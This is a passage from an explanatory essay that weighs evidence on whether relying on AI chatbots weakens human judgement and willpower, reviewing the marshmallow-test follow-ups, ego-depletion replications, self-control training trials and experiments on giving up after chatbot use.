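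*PAUSE* argues that, for people who habitually accept a chatbot's output, a loss of judgement is the hardest kind of loss to detect. Someone who can no longer write essays will notice when facing a blank page, but someone who can no longer judge them may not notice, because each essay still looks fine.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) models the problem mathematically. Each person has a stock of unaided ability, *k*, and a stock of debt, *b*, which is work produced with AI that they could not have reproduced, verified or corrected alone. In each period they choose *a*, the share of the demanding steps they hand over to AI, and *x*, the effort they put into practice without help, which reduces the debt. Using AI purely as a tutor or to check one's own reasoning counts as *a* = 0. If a junior analyst files twenty good AI-written reports but could defend only five of them under questioning, the other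 fifteen are debt, though the analyst's manager can't tell this from the reports.

The same can happen to a whole team. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term "cognitive debt" for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its own system. Someone who cannot check a piece of code can normally ask a colleague, but this doesn't work if the colleague had an AI write their part too.

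Experiments show that delegating to AI can stop people from learning, and that people with stronger reasoning skills catch more planted errors. But nobody has followed the same people for long enough to show that delegating made them worse at checking, and that this led them to delegate more.

People can also check many answers they couldn't have produced themselves. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku is right, and someone who can't write a program can still run one and see whether it does what they wanted. A reader can look up a quotation or compare a claim with a second source, as some of Rani's participants said they had learned to do. These checks are weakest where a mistake is hard to see from the result, as with a legal strategy, a diagnosis or a program that fails only in unusual cases. Asking a second AI helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

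Institutions can also make people show that they understand work they may have produced with AI. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced such a rule for 2027. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but every submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. A difficult proof used to be good evidence that its author understood it, and the committee now asks for that evidence separately. An author could still rehearse an AI-written explanation, but live questions from a reviewer would make that much harder.

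## The marshmallow test and what it predicts

Checking an AI's answer takes effort as well as knowledge, so the worry about AI extends to willpower. Many people believe that children build willpower by waiting and trying hard at small things, and that this willpower shapes the rest of their lives. If they are right, tools that remove small delays and difficulties could do lasting damage, even to people who lose no particular skill.

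The best-known evidence for this belief is the marshmallow test, in which a young child can have one treat now or two later. The test supports the worry only if waiting affects how people's lives turn out and everyday experience changes how well they wait. The long-running research on the test is mostly about later life, which is a separate question from whether practice strengthens self-control.

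### Mischel's experiments at Stanford

The psychologist Walter Mischel and his students tested more than 600 children at Stanford University's Bing Nursery School in the late 1960s and early 1970s. *Predicting Adolescent Cognitive and Self-Regulatory Competencies From Preschool Delay of Gratification* (Shoda, Mischel and Peake, 1990) describes the procedure. An experimenter took each child, usually about four years old, into a room with nothing to play with, showed them a smaller and a larger reward, such as one marshmallow and two, and then left. Children got the larger reward if they waited for the experimenter to come back. They could end the wait at any time by ringing a bell, but then they got only the smaller reward. The longest wait was usually 15 minutes, though the instructions did not mention a time.

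Mischel wanted to know what made waiting easier. Among the 185 children whose parents later answered his questions, those who could see the treats and got no advice waited about 6 minutes on average, while those whose treats were out of sight waited nearly 10. When children could see the treats, thinking about something fun or imagining that the marshmallows were clouds made waiting easier, but thinking about eating them made it harder. Pigeons also hold out longer when something distracts them or hides the food, according to Scientific American's *To Predict Success in Children, Look Beyond Willpower*.

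So waiting depends partly on where a child looks and what they think about. An adult can explain these tricks in a sentence, and many children work them out for themselves. In a later experiment, covering the treats made no difference to children aged six and over, presumably because they already knew how to distract themselves.

### High correlations in a group of 35

In the early 1980s, Mischel's team asked parents how their children had turned out. Parents of 185 of the 550 children who had taken the standard test replied, and 94 reported SAT scores. Shoda and colleagues expected waiting to predict the scores only among children who had seen the treats and received no advice, because only they had needed to find their own way of coping. The table shows the correlations between waiting time and SAT scores.

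| Conditions of the test | Children | Verbal score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats visible, no advice | 35 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Treats hidden, no advice | 33 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Treats visible, advice given | 14 | −0.40 | −0.26 |
| Treats hidden, advice given | 12 | −0.21 | −0.23 |

With a correlation of 0.57, a few minutes of behaviour at age four accounted for about a third of the differences in maths scores some 13 years later. That would be remarkable, but it comes from 35 children, nearly all from a university community. The true correlation could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.76 for maths and from 0.10 to 0.66 for the verbal test. The verbal correlation was 0.74 for the 18 girls and 0.02 for the 17 boys.

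Shoda and colleagues warned that their small sample could exaggerate the link, and that a stable home might explain both a child's patience and their later success. The public mostly ignored these warnings. UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test’s Predictive Powers* describes how schools put the test into their lessons and how Sesame Street's Cookie Monster learned to wait. In a 2015 television interview, Mischel said it was "a serious misinterpretation" to think that a child who doesn't wait is doomed.

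### A larger and more varied group

In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) used data from a study that followed American children from birth at ten sites. The data covered 918 children who took a version of the test with a seven-minute limit at age four and a half, then took reading and maths tests at 15. The researchers concentrated on the 552 children whose mothers had no college degree. These children were more like American children in general, and a smaller share of them reached the seven-minute limit (45 percent, compared with 68 percent of the others).

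Among the 552, the correlation between waiting and achievement at 15 was 0.24, about half the size of the Bing correlations. It fell to 0.08 after adjustment for family background, the home and the child's early development. It fell to 0.05, which could easily be chance, after further adjustment for the child's abilities and behaviour at the time of the test. Waiting did not predict behaviour problems at 15, even before adjustment.

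The next table groups children by how long they waited and shows, in standard deviations, how far each group's achievement at age 15 was above that of children who gave up within 20 seconds.

| Time waited | Before adjustment | After adjusting for background, home and early development |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds to 2 minutes | +0.35 | +0.23 |
| 2 to 7 minutes | +0.46 | +0.30 |
| The full 7 minutes | +0.65 | +0.23 |

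After adjustment, children who lasted more than 20 seconds but gave up within two minutes did as well at 15 as those who waited all seven minutes. Shoda and colleagues had thought that children who wait longer have mental strategies that keep helping them for years, but hardly any child needs a strategy to wait 20 seconds. The children who could not wait that long may simply have been impulsive. Waiting time also correlated more strongly with scores on a maths test taken at the same age (0.37) than with adults' ratings of the child's self-control (0.24), so the marshmallow test seems to measure ability at least as much as willpower.

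In 2024, a team that included two of the same researchers reported on 702 of these children at age 26. Only two outcomes were clearly linked to waiting time, and the table gives their correlations with it before and after adjustment.

| Outcome at 26 | No adjustment | Adjusted for background, home and early development | Also adjusted for ability and behaviour at four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
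| Body mass index | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Children who waited three minutes longer went on to get about four more months of education on average, but this difference disappeared after adjustment. In the main analysis, waiting time had no clear link with earnings, debt, depression, drug use, risk-taking, impulsiveness or contact with the police, even before adjustment.

Body mass index is a possible exception. Children who waited the full seven minutes had a BMI about one point lower at 26 than the rest, even after every adjustment. But the researchers made many comparisons and had not planned this one, so the difference may be due to chance. Because the test uses sweets, it may also partly measure how children eat.

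### The Bing children in their forties

Mischel helped to run another follow-up of the pupils he had tested, but he died in 2018, before it was published. In *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* (2019), Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues surveyed 113 of the pupils, at an average age of 46, about 11 outcomes, including wealth, income, debt, education and health habits. To avoid picking out lucky results, they published their predictions and methods before looking at the correlations.

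The researchers predicted that how long children waited at age four would have almost no correlation with the 11 outcomes, and they were right. The average correlation was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of about −0.08 to 0.12. An index of self-control that combined the waiting time with 85 questionnaire ratings had a higher average correlation, 0.19. Parents had given some of the ratings when the children were about 17, and the participants had rated themselves at about 27 and 37. Removing the waiting time from the index did not change how well it predicted the outcomes.

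The index's advantage is more likely to come from combining many answers over two decades, whereas the marshmallow test records one morning's behaviour, than from hindsight. A single questionnaire item had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the outcomes, the same as waiting time among the 34 people who had taken the version of the test that Shoda and colleagues thought most revealing. People who are doing well at 37 may look back and call themselves good planners, so the index could partly reflect success rather than predict it. But the parents' ratings at 17 predicted the outcomes about as well, question for question, as the participants' own ratings 20 years later.

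This follow-up has weaknesses too. Nearly everyone in it had a college degree, so education varied little, and 113 people are too few to detect a weak link. Small samples can also produce links that later studies don't find. A 2013 study connected short waits at Bing with higher body weight at about age 36, but according to UCLA Anderson Review, the link was absent in the new sample, even though that sample included more than half of the earlier participants.

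Self-control may still be important. In Dunedin, New Zealand, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues averaged many reports of children's self-control up to the age of 11. Children who scored 1 SD higher had incomes 0.24 SD higher at 32, and self-control still predicted how adults fared after the researchers adjusted for intelligence and family background. People who fear that AI will weaken willpower have better evidence from Dunedin than from the marshmallow test that willpower matters, though it is still correlational.

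### What adjustment takes away

Some researchers think the newer data support Mischel. In a reply to Watts and colleagues, covered in Neuroscience News' *Is the marshmallow test still valid?*, Armin Falk, Fabian Kosse and a co-author point out that children who waited did significantly better on tests ten years later. Collins (2018) also argues, in the blog post *Is the marshmallow test just a measure of affluence?*, that the original finding largely held up, since one observation of a small child still predicted achievement.

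The two camps are partly answering different questions. The unadjusted correlation is the right one for predicting which four-year-olds will do well. But to know what would happen if AI made a person less patient and changed nothing else about them, we need the effect of patience alone.

Adjustment is supposed to isolate that effect, but it can also remove part of it. Suppose, as an invented example with everything measured in SDs, that waiting and early ability have a correlation of 0.3. Each SD of ability adds 0.5 to later achievement, and waiting adds 0.05 directly. The unadjusted correlation between waiting and achievement is then

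0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20,

and adjusting for ability reduces it to 0.05. If patient children become more able because they sit still and listen, ability is one of the ways in which patience works. Its full effect is 0.20, and the adjustment has hidden three-quarters of it. If instead able children find it easier to wait, the effect of patience is only 0.05 and the adjustment has done its job. The data look exactly the same in both cases.

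Adjusting only for family circumstances avoids most of this problem, because a four-year-old's patience can't change her mother's schooling. In the follow-up at 26, that adjustment alone cut the link with education from 0.17 to 0.04. Most of the link seems to come from the families children grew up in. Some of the drop may also occur because one short test is a rough measure, so more of the variation left after removing family differences is chance.

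Michaelson and Munakata (2020), in *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions*, independently analysed data on the same American children and reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared children who waited the full seven minutes with all the others, used a fuller measure of behaviour problems, and analysed the whole sample together. Children who waited scored 0.23 SD lower on behaviour problems at 15, and the gap was still 0.18 SD after adjusting for behaviour problems at age four. The links with achievement and social skills did not hold up after the same adjustment.

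Michaelson and Munakata also asked why waiting predicted behaviour. Waiting alone accounted for about 3 percent of the differences in teenagers' behaviour problems. Adding measures of self-control raised this to 17 percent, and adding measures of social support instead raised it to 30 percent. They conclude that the test predicts behaviour mainly because it reflects a child's surroundings. However, support was measured from age four to 15, and teenagers who behave badly may lose support as a result.

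In the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings*, Watts says he expects that teaching children to wait, without improving their broader abilities, would have very small effects on their later lives. If he is right, a modest loss of patience from using convenient tools should also have very small effects, unless the tools weaken those broader abilities too.

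### When giving up is reasonable

A child who eats the marshmallow may have good reasons. According to Scientific American, Celeste Kidd realised while volunteering at a shelter for homeless families in California that the children there would eat the treat straight away, because anything they had could be taken from them at any time.

*Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) tested the idea on 28 children aged three to five. Before the test, each child worked on an art project with a researcher, who offered worn crayons now or much better supplies if the child waited. She later made a similar offer with stickers. Both times, she brought what she had promised to half the children, chosen at random, and returned to the others with nothing and apologised. Then she put a marshmallow on the table, promised a second one if the child waited, and left for up to 15 minutes.

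| | After a reliable adult | After an unreliable adult |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Waited the full 15 minutes | 9 of 14 children | 1 of 14 children |

A few minutes with an unreliable adult can't have destroyed a child's self-control, so the difference most likely came from what the children expected. If *p* is the chance that a second marshmallow arrives and *q* is the chance that someone takes the first one away, a child who waits can expect 1 + *p* − *q* marshmallows, while a child who eats at once gets 1. Waiting makes sense only if *p* − *q* is large enough to make up for the boredom. A child from a stable home may put *p* near 1 and *q* near 0, but a child in a crowded shelter may have learned that *q* is larger than *p*.

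The experiment was small, and the adult who broke the promises also ran the marshmallow test only minutes later. It shows that trust can greatly change how long children wait, but it doesn't show how much of the ordinary difference between children comes from trust. Kidd and colleagues accept that self-control still matters.

Later experiments support the basic finding. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* reports that children waited about 12 minutes on average in the baseline condition, but only 7 to 9 minutes after an adult had broken commitments. *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* reports that five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner had promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure.

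Giving up partway through the wait can also be reasonable. Medical Xpress' *Quitting marshmallow test can be a rational decision* (2013) covers research by Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable on rewards that arrive at an uncertain time. A child might think the adult will probably be back within three minutes but could otherwise be gone for half an hour. Waiting is a good bet at the start. If the adult isn't back after four minutes, the child should expect to wait another 26. Eating the marshmallow may then be the better choice, even though it looks to an observer just like willpower running out.

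Someone used to instant answers may give up on a slow task because they expect less from waiting, even though their capacity for effort hasn't changed. Expectations can change quickly in either direction, as they did in Kidd's experiment, so this loss of patience might be easy to reverse.

### Children have been waiting longer

In 2018, Stephanie Carlson, Mischel, Shoda and others compared how long 840 American children aged three to five waited in the late 1960s, the 1980s and the 2000s. Out of a possible 10 minutes, children in the 2000s waited about two minutes longer than those in the 1960s and one minute longer than those in the 1980s. If modern convenience had been weakening self-control for decades, they should have waited less. Most of the adults the researchers surveyed had expected children's waits to get shorter.

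John Protzko (2020) reached the same conclusion from some 30 studies covering about 50 years. Waiting times rose by almost a fifth of a standard deviation per decade. Over 50 years, that would mean the average child waits longer than about four in five children did in the 1960s. Protzko also asked 260 experts on children's cognitive development how they thought waiting times had changed. About half predicted a decline, a third predicted no change, and about one in six correctly predicted a rise.

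Rising waiting times count against the claim that television, fast food and the internet have made each generation less patient, but they don't prove that willpower has grown. Carlson and colleagues suggest that more children now go to preschool, where they practise waiting for adults, and that better abstract thinking may also help. Children may also trust strangers' promises more, or find a marshmallow less exciting than their grandparents did. The averages also can't show whether children would have become even more patient without modern convenience.

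People who cite the marshmallow test as evidence that small acts of patience shape a life can't easily dismiss it when it shows patience rising. Those who reject it as a poor measure of willpower can dismiss that result, but they also lose the most famous evidence that early willpower matters.

Nearly all of these results predate chatbots. Children born when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are only now turning four, the age at which Mischel tested his pupils. Repeating Carlson's comparison with them would show whether the rise has continued, but so much else has changed in young children's lives that researchers would struggle to attribute the result to AI.

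## Whether practice at effort strengthens willpower

People who fear that willpower will "atrophy" when machines do the hard work are comparing it to a muscle. In the 1990s the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues turned that comparison into a theory, which predicted that effort would tire willpower for a while and that regular effort would strengthen it over weeks or months.

If effort drains willpower, a manager who has a chatbot write the morning's reports should have more patience left for the evening. But if effort builds willpower, the same manager should have less patience after a few years of not writing reports. Only the second prediction supports the worry that relying on AI weakens willpower, but psychologists have argued far more about the first.

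### Radishes and chocolate

In *Ego depletion* (1998), Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues sat hungry students near freshly baked chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. They told some to eat only radishes and let others eat the chocolate. Another group saw no food. All the students then worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, the chocolate eaters after about 19 and the students who saw no food after about 21.

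The researchers concluded that resisting the chocolate had used up something the students needed for the puzzles. In their other experiments, people solved fewer anagrams after suppressing their emotions, and gave up sooner after making a meaningful personal choice. Because resisting, choosing and persisting are so different, the researchers proposed that all three draw on one limited resource. They called running low on it ego depletion.

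*The Strength Model of Self-Control* (Baumeister, Vohs and Tice, 2007) later refined the theory. Depleted people performed well if they were paid enough, and people held back more when they expected to need self-control again soon. They seemed to be saving willpower, as tired athletes save strength, rather than running out of it. This makes the theory harder to tell apart from a simpler one, that people who have just done something unpleasant feel they have done their share. Baumeister and colleagues reject it, partly because depleted people put up with more boredom on a second task than other people did.

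### Large replications of the depletion effect

In 2010 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues pooled the published experiments and found that an earlier act of self-control worsened later performance by 0.62 SD. Carter and McCullough (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control* and found strong signs that studies with disappointing results had stayed unpublished. After they corrected for this publication bias, the effect was no different from zero.

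Statistical corrections can only estimate what is missing, so groups of laboratories ran new experiments, choosing their methods and analyses before collecting data. Hagger and Chatzisarantis organised the first, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). The second was *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020). Kathleen Vohs, one of the theory's supporters, led the third, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021).

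| Project | Laboratories | Participants | Depletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger's, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 SD (margin −0.07 to 0.15) |
| The 2020 replication | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 SD, or 0.16 without people who may have answered at random |
| Vohs's, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 SD, or 0.08 with nobody left out |

If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person who has already exerted self-control will do worse about 51 times in 100 if the effect is 0.04 SD, and about 67 times in 100 if it is 0.62 SD. The effects in the 2020 project and in Vohs's full sample were statistically significant but very small. In Vohs's planned analysis, the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of about the size her team had expected.

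Supporters of the theory reply that the replications did not tire people enough. In the original version of the task used in Hagger's 2016 replication, people first got into the habit of crossing out every letter *e* in a text, and then had to override the habit when the rules changed. Dang (2016) points out that the replication gave people the complicated rules without first building the habit. Baumeister complains in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that the organisers rejected the procedures he suggested and used a short computer task instead. He also reports that a new project by several dozen researchers, published in 2025, found a clear and fairly large effect.

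The objection has some support, because Vohs's team found a larger effect among participants who felt more tired. But that comparison was exploratory, and people who tire easily may also give up easily. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the original experiments, which reported large effects after people briefly resisted chocolate. If depletion now requires a long and exhausting task, the theory is much closer to the ordinary observation that hard mental work makes people tired.

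### Training willpower with small exercises

To test the second prediction, researchers typically ask people to spend two weeks on small acts of self-control, such as sitting up straight, avoiding slang or brushing their teeth with the wrong hand. They then measure self-control on an unrelated task. The task has to be unrelated because people get better at whatever they practise, while the theory predicts that practising good posture will also make it easier to diet or quit smoking.

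The first trial, *Longitudinal improvement of self-regulation through practice* (1999), had 69 American students and reported that self-regulation improved in those who did exercises, compared with those who did none. In *Building Self-Control Strength* (2010), 92 adults spent two weeks cutting back on sweets, squeezing a handgrip or doing tasks that needed no self-control. Those who had practised self-control became better at stopping themselves from pressing a key when they saw or heard a stop signal.

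An early review of nine studies of willpower training found an average gain of 1.07 standard deviations (SD), which would make the training one of the most effective treatments in psychology. But three of the nine studies had extraordinarily large effects. One effect was more than 8 SD, which is not believable because it would mean practically every trained person outperformed every untrained one.

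Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues (2017) pooled 33 randomised studies, 10 of them unpublished, in *Does self-control training improve self-control?*, a much more thorough review. They found an average gain of 0.30 SD (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.42), which fell to between 0.13 and 0.24 SD after correction for publication bias, depending on the method. At the corrected size, a trained person would show more self-control than an untrained one about 54 to 57 times in 100.

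The measured gains may overstate what the exercises do. Gains tended to be larger when the comparison group did nothing, and when the theory's proponents had helped to write the study. People who spend two weeks on an exercise expect to improve, so they may try harder on the final test than people who did nothing. Friese and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that practice at overriding impulses caused the gains.

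Miles, Sheeran and colleagues (2016), in *Does Self-Control Improve With Practice?*, ran a trial designed to avoid this problem. Their 174 British students followed a six-week programme, three times the usual length. One group used their weaker hand for everyday tasks, and another did computer exercises that required holding back a response. One comparison group solved maths and language problems each day, and another only filled in a weekly questionnaire. The researchers told everyone that the study was about "brain training" and did not mention self-control.

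The students completed about 28 or 29 of the 30 daily sessions, but the trial found no effect of training on any measure of self-control. Trained students could not hold a handgrip for longer after a series of tiring tasks, ate just as much chocolate, and were no better at breaking habits or avoiding distractions in daily life. The trial also failed to reproduce ego depletion, since students held the handgrip for longer after the tiring tasks (57 seconds) than before them (48 seconds). With 174 students, the trial could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 standard deviations on any one measure.

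Students who had used their weaker hand nevertheless believed, more than the others did, that their self-control had improved. This is a reason to distrust trials that ask people to rate their own willpower. Lee and Kemmelmeier (2017), in *How reliable are the effects of self-control training?*, also had people use their weaker hand for two weeks and found no improvement in a physical test, a computer test or people's own reports.

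Teaching people how to control themselves seems to work better than having them repeat small acts of restraint. Friese and colleagues cite a review in which lessons in self-control skills improved children's and adolescents' self-control by 0.32 SD and reduced delinquency by 0.27 SD. This agrees with Mischel's finding that children waited longer for a marshmallow when they thought about something else.

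### Practice at thinking in Indian schools

The best evidence that practice at effort has wide benefits comes from children practising sustained thought. Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, studied 1,636 pupils, most from poor families, in grades 1 to 5 at six private schools near Lucknow, India. They rarely concentrated alone for long. Lessons were mostly recitation in crowded rooms, and many pupils could not attempt the few problems teachers wrote on the board.

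The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to one of three groups. One group solved maths problems on a tablet that adjusted the difficulty to suit each pupil. Another used a tablet to solve puzzles without words or numbers, such as mazes. The third had the usual study period, in which pupils copied a few problems from the board and then did as they liked. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes and took place one to three times a week from August to January, so the tablet groups got 10 to 20 extra hours of concentrated work.

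**Measuring endurance.** Brown and colleagues measured cognitive endurance by how much pupils' performance fell in the course of a test. Pupils may do badly at the end of a test because they are tired or because the last questions are hard. To separate the two, the researchers put the questions in random order, so that each question came early for some pupils and late for others. They also gave pupils plenty of time. They could then calculate

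decline = (share right when early − share right when late) / share right when early

for the same questions. They did this in listening comprehension, a reasoning test made of visual patterns, and maths. In the usual study group the decline averaged 12 percent.

| Compared with the usual study period | Maths practice | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Decline in the second half of the tests | 21.9% smaller | 22.0% smaller |
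| Computer tests of sustained attention | +0.05 SD | +0.04 SD (7 times in 100 by chance) |
| Attentiveness in class, rated by observers | +0.11 SD | +0.06 SD (12 times in 100 by chance) |

Reducing the decline by about a fifth changes scores only slightly, because the decline was small to begin with. If 50 percent of pupils get a question right when it comes first and 44 percent when it comes last, reducing the decline by 22 percent raises the second figure to about 45.3 percent.

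School marks also rose, by 0.10 SD in Hindi and 0.09 SD in English and in maths. These gains came from only 10 to 20 hours of practice and are close to the median effect Kraft found for education programmes. The pupils who did puzzles gained about as much as those who did maths. Puzzles such as mazes don't teach Hindi, so the practice must have improved something more general. The researchers also tried to keep teachers from knowing each pupil's group, which makes biased marking less likely.

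**Endurance or motivation.** Trained pupils did little better than the others at the start of the tests and pulled ahead only later. This suggests that the training improved their endurance, since greater confidence or a better memory should have helped throughout. The researchers also offered some pupils toys for high scores, which improved performance at the start but did not slow the decline, so motivation alone did not prevent fatigue.

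However, practice did not make pupils less discouraged by hard questions. They still tended to do worse on a question if the one before it had been too hard for them. The trial therefore shows that children became better at staying focused, which is only part of willpower.

The result conflicts with the view of Cash and colleagues that training basic abilities rarely helps with anything but the trained task. Brown and colleagues answer that earlier experiments on attention had only 15 to 35 people per group, too few to detect wider benefits, and mostly involved people with attention problems. The setting probably matters too, because a child who has hardly ever worked alone for 20 minutes has much more to gain from doing so than a university student.

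This may also help explain why the British trial found no benefit. Its students had already studied for years, and one comparison group spent six weeks on difficult maths and language problems, much like the Indian pupils who improved. Miles and colleagues were testing whether practice at holding back impulses builds willpower. If sustained thinking builds it too, including that group in the comparison could have hidden the benefit.

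Ordinary schooling seems to have a similar effect if the school is good enough. In separate data, Brown and colleagues compared children of nearly the same age whose birthdays fell on either side of the cut-off for starting school, so that some had a year more schooling than others. The extra year reduced the decline by about three times as much as the tablet sessions had. The benefit came mainly from better schools and those that set more independent work, and there was none at the worst schools.

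### Rewarded effort

The muscle model leaves out whether effort is rewarded, and the psychologist Robert Eisenberger argued in 1992 that this is what matters. In his theory of learned industriousness, people whose hard work is repeatedly rewarded come to associate the feeling of effort with the reward, so effort becomes less unpleasant, even on unfamiliar tasks. In a 1983 experiment by Eisenberger and Fred Masterson, college students given difficult problems were later less likely to cheat on anagrams than students given easy problems.

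On this account, people learn that effort is worth making, but nothing in them gets stronger, and they can also learn the opposite. A pupil who gets top marks for homework written by a chatbot is rewarded for very little effort, and might come to find ordinary homework more tiresome. After a bad exam result, the pupil could learn that effort is worth making after all. The theory fits the worry about AI better than the muscle model does, but experiments like Eisenberger and Masterson's are too short to show whether years of easy rewards have a lasting effect.

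### Relying on a helpful partner

People also hand over some of their self-control to one another. A husband who always suggests an evening run spares his wife the effort of deciding to go. In 2011 the psychologists Gráinne Fitzsimons and Eli Finkel asked some women in relationships to think about a way their partner helped with their health and fitness goals. These women planned to put less effort into those goals over the following week than women who had thought about their partner's help with something else. They called this "outsourcing" self-regulation.

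Planning less effort may be sensible if the partner really does help, and it frees effort for other goals. It would become a problem if the partner left or gave less help than expected. The experiment measured intentions just after people had thought about their partner, so it could not show whether they had become less capable of exercising alone. It supports the first claim in the argument, that people do less when help is at hand, and extends it from mental work to willpower.

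### Whether disuse weakens self-control

The training trials add practice and look for a gain. None of them takes practice away from people who are used to it and then measures their self-control, so they provide no evidence that willpower weakens without practice. The closest evidence is Brown and colleagues' separate comparison of children with and without an extra year of school, but in the worst schools the extra year neither built nor reduced endurance, which resembles failing to develop a skill more than losing one.

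The little evidence on fading suggests instead that the gains can last. Three to five months after the tablet sessions ended, with a long school holiday in between, the trained pupils still had better endurance than the others. By contrast, an athlete who stopped training for that long would have lost a good deal of fitness.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrow part of the muscle idea. Sustained thinking can improve with practice, at least in children who have had little of it, and the improvement carries over to other mental work. Small acts of restraint probably do little for willpower in general. The strongest reason for concern is that young children may get a chatbot before they have learned to concentrate. There is less reason for concern about the Chinese pupils, although Strömberg and colleagues suggest that lost endurance contributed to their falling exam marks. Those pupils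 still studied for about 40 hours a week, so they had plenty of practice at concentrating.

Schools could test directly whether mental endurance weakens when people stop using it. They could give pupils a test with its questions in random order just before the long summer holiday, randomly assign half of them to do 20 minutes of hard puzzles a day over the holiday, and repeat the test in the autumn. If the performance of pupils without puzzles fell faster during the autumn test than it had during the summer one, and the other pupils' did not, that would be the first good evidence that endurance weakens in this way.

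## Giving up sooner after using a chatbot

The training trials required extra effort from people. Liu and colleagues instead reduced some participants' effort for about ten minutes by giving them a chatbot, then measured how readily people gave up. Their three randomised experiments, with 1,222 participants in all, are the most direct test so far of the last claim in the chain, that people used to quick answers tolerate effort less. The chatbot users gave up more often than people who had worked alone. If willpower tired like a muscle, the chatbot users should have been fresher and given up less often.

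### Three experiments with a free skip button

The researchers recruited people online to work through a series of problems and randomly gave some of them a chatbot running GPT-5. They then removed the chatbot, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and the instructions told them that their pay did not depend on right answers. The researchers used skipping as a measure of persistence.

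Two of the experiments used fractions, from simple sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to calculations with several steps. The other used SAT-style reading questions. For each question, participants read two short texts on one topic, such as whether esports are sports, and worked out how one author would respond to the other. The table shows the results for the three final problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
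|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 354 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, 667 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 201 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping in the larger experiment on fractions could be due to chance. In the reading experiment, the gap in solved problems was 0.42 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.73.

Skipped problems counted as wrong, so some of the former AI users' lower scores came from giving up. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from problems they tried and got wrong. In the smaller fractions experiment, former AI users solved 71 percent of the problems they attempted, while the other group solved 83 percent. The former AI users may have known less, or they may have tried less hard without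 skipping.

People also dropped out of the two groups at different rates in the smaller fractions experiment. Someone who finds fractions hard may give up on a set of twelve problems when working alone, but finish it with a chatbot that supplies the answers. The group without AI would then have lost its weakest members and scored higher at the end than the chatbot group, even if the chatbot had done no harm.

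The larger fractions experiment dealt with this by having everyone try three fraction problems alone before they learned which group they were in. The chatbot could not have affected this pretest, so its results could be used to compare people who had started at the same level. Among the 283 people who got all three right, those who then used AI solved 78 percent of the final problems and the others solved 85 percent. The two groups' skipping rates differed by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

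The researchers also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did, so that both groups lost a source of help. With these improvements, the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6, or roughly one fewer problem solved for every six people. Flaws in the original design probably caused part of the original gap.

The best evidence on giving up therefore comes from the reading experiment, which was also the smallest. After exclusions, it compared 85 people who had used AI with 83 who had not. The AI users skipped about 20 of their 255 final problems, and the others skipped two or three of 249. To guard against uneven dropout, the researchers also left out the two AI users with the lowest scores. The AI group's skip rate fell from 8 to 6 percent, still clearly higher than the other group's. Those two people accounted for roughly a quarter of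 the skipping, so the exact rate is unreliable.

### People who asked for answers

The chatbot already had access to each problem, so people barely had to type anything to get an answer. In the larger experiment on fractions, 61 percent of the AI group mainly asked for answers, which counts as delegating. The instructions had encouraged this by inviting people to ask for "hints, answers, or solutions".

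The losses were concentrated among people who had asked the chatbot for answers. On the final problems, they did worse than they had on their own pretest, and worse than people who had asked for hints, people who had ignored the chatbot and people who had never had one. If nobody else in the AI group lost anything, the group's average loss of 6 points would mean an average loss of about 10 points for those who asked for answers.

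This pattern does not prove that asking for answers caused the harm, because people chose how to use the chatbot. Some participants probably wanted to finish as quickly as possible, so they would have asked for answers and then skipped problems once they lost access to the chatbot. They might have skipped just as many without ever having one. The group without AI also contained such people, but nothing they did identified them.

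People who later asked the chatbot for answers had solved and skipped about as many pretest problems as everyone else, so they were not simply worse at fractions. But three short problems such as 1/2 ÷ 1/4 are a poor test of who will lose patience after a dozen harder ones. Liu and colleagues leave the matter open. To settle it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives only hints.

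### Why people gave up

One of two explanations Liu and colleagues propose is that the chatbot changes people's sense of how long a task should take. After it has answered a dozen questions in a few seconds each, two minutes with pen and paper feels slow. People get used to fast answers, and each task they hand over makes the next one feel more tedious to do alone.

The other explanation is that people don't learn what they are capable of. Someone who works through a problem learns the method and that they can do it. Without that experience, people cannot judge whether a hard problem is worth more time, so they may stop too early.

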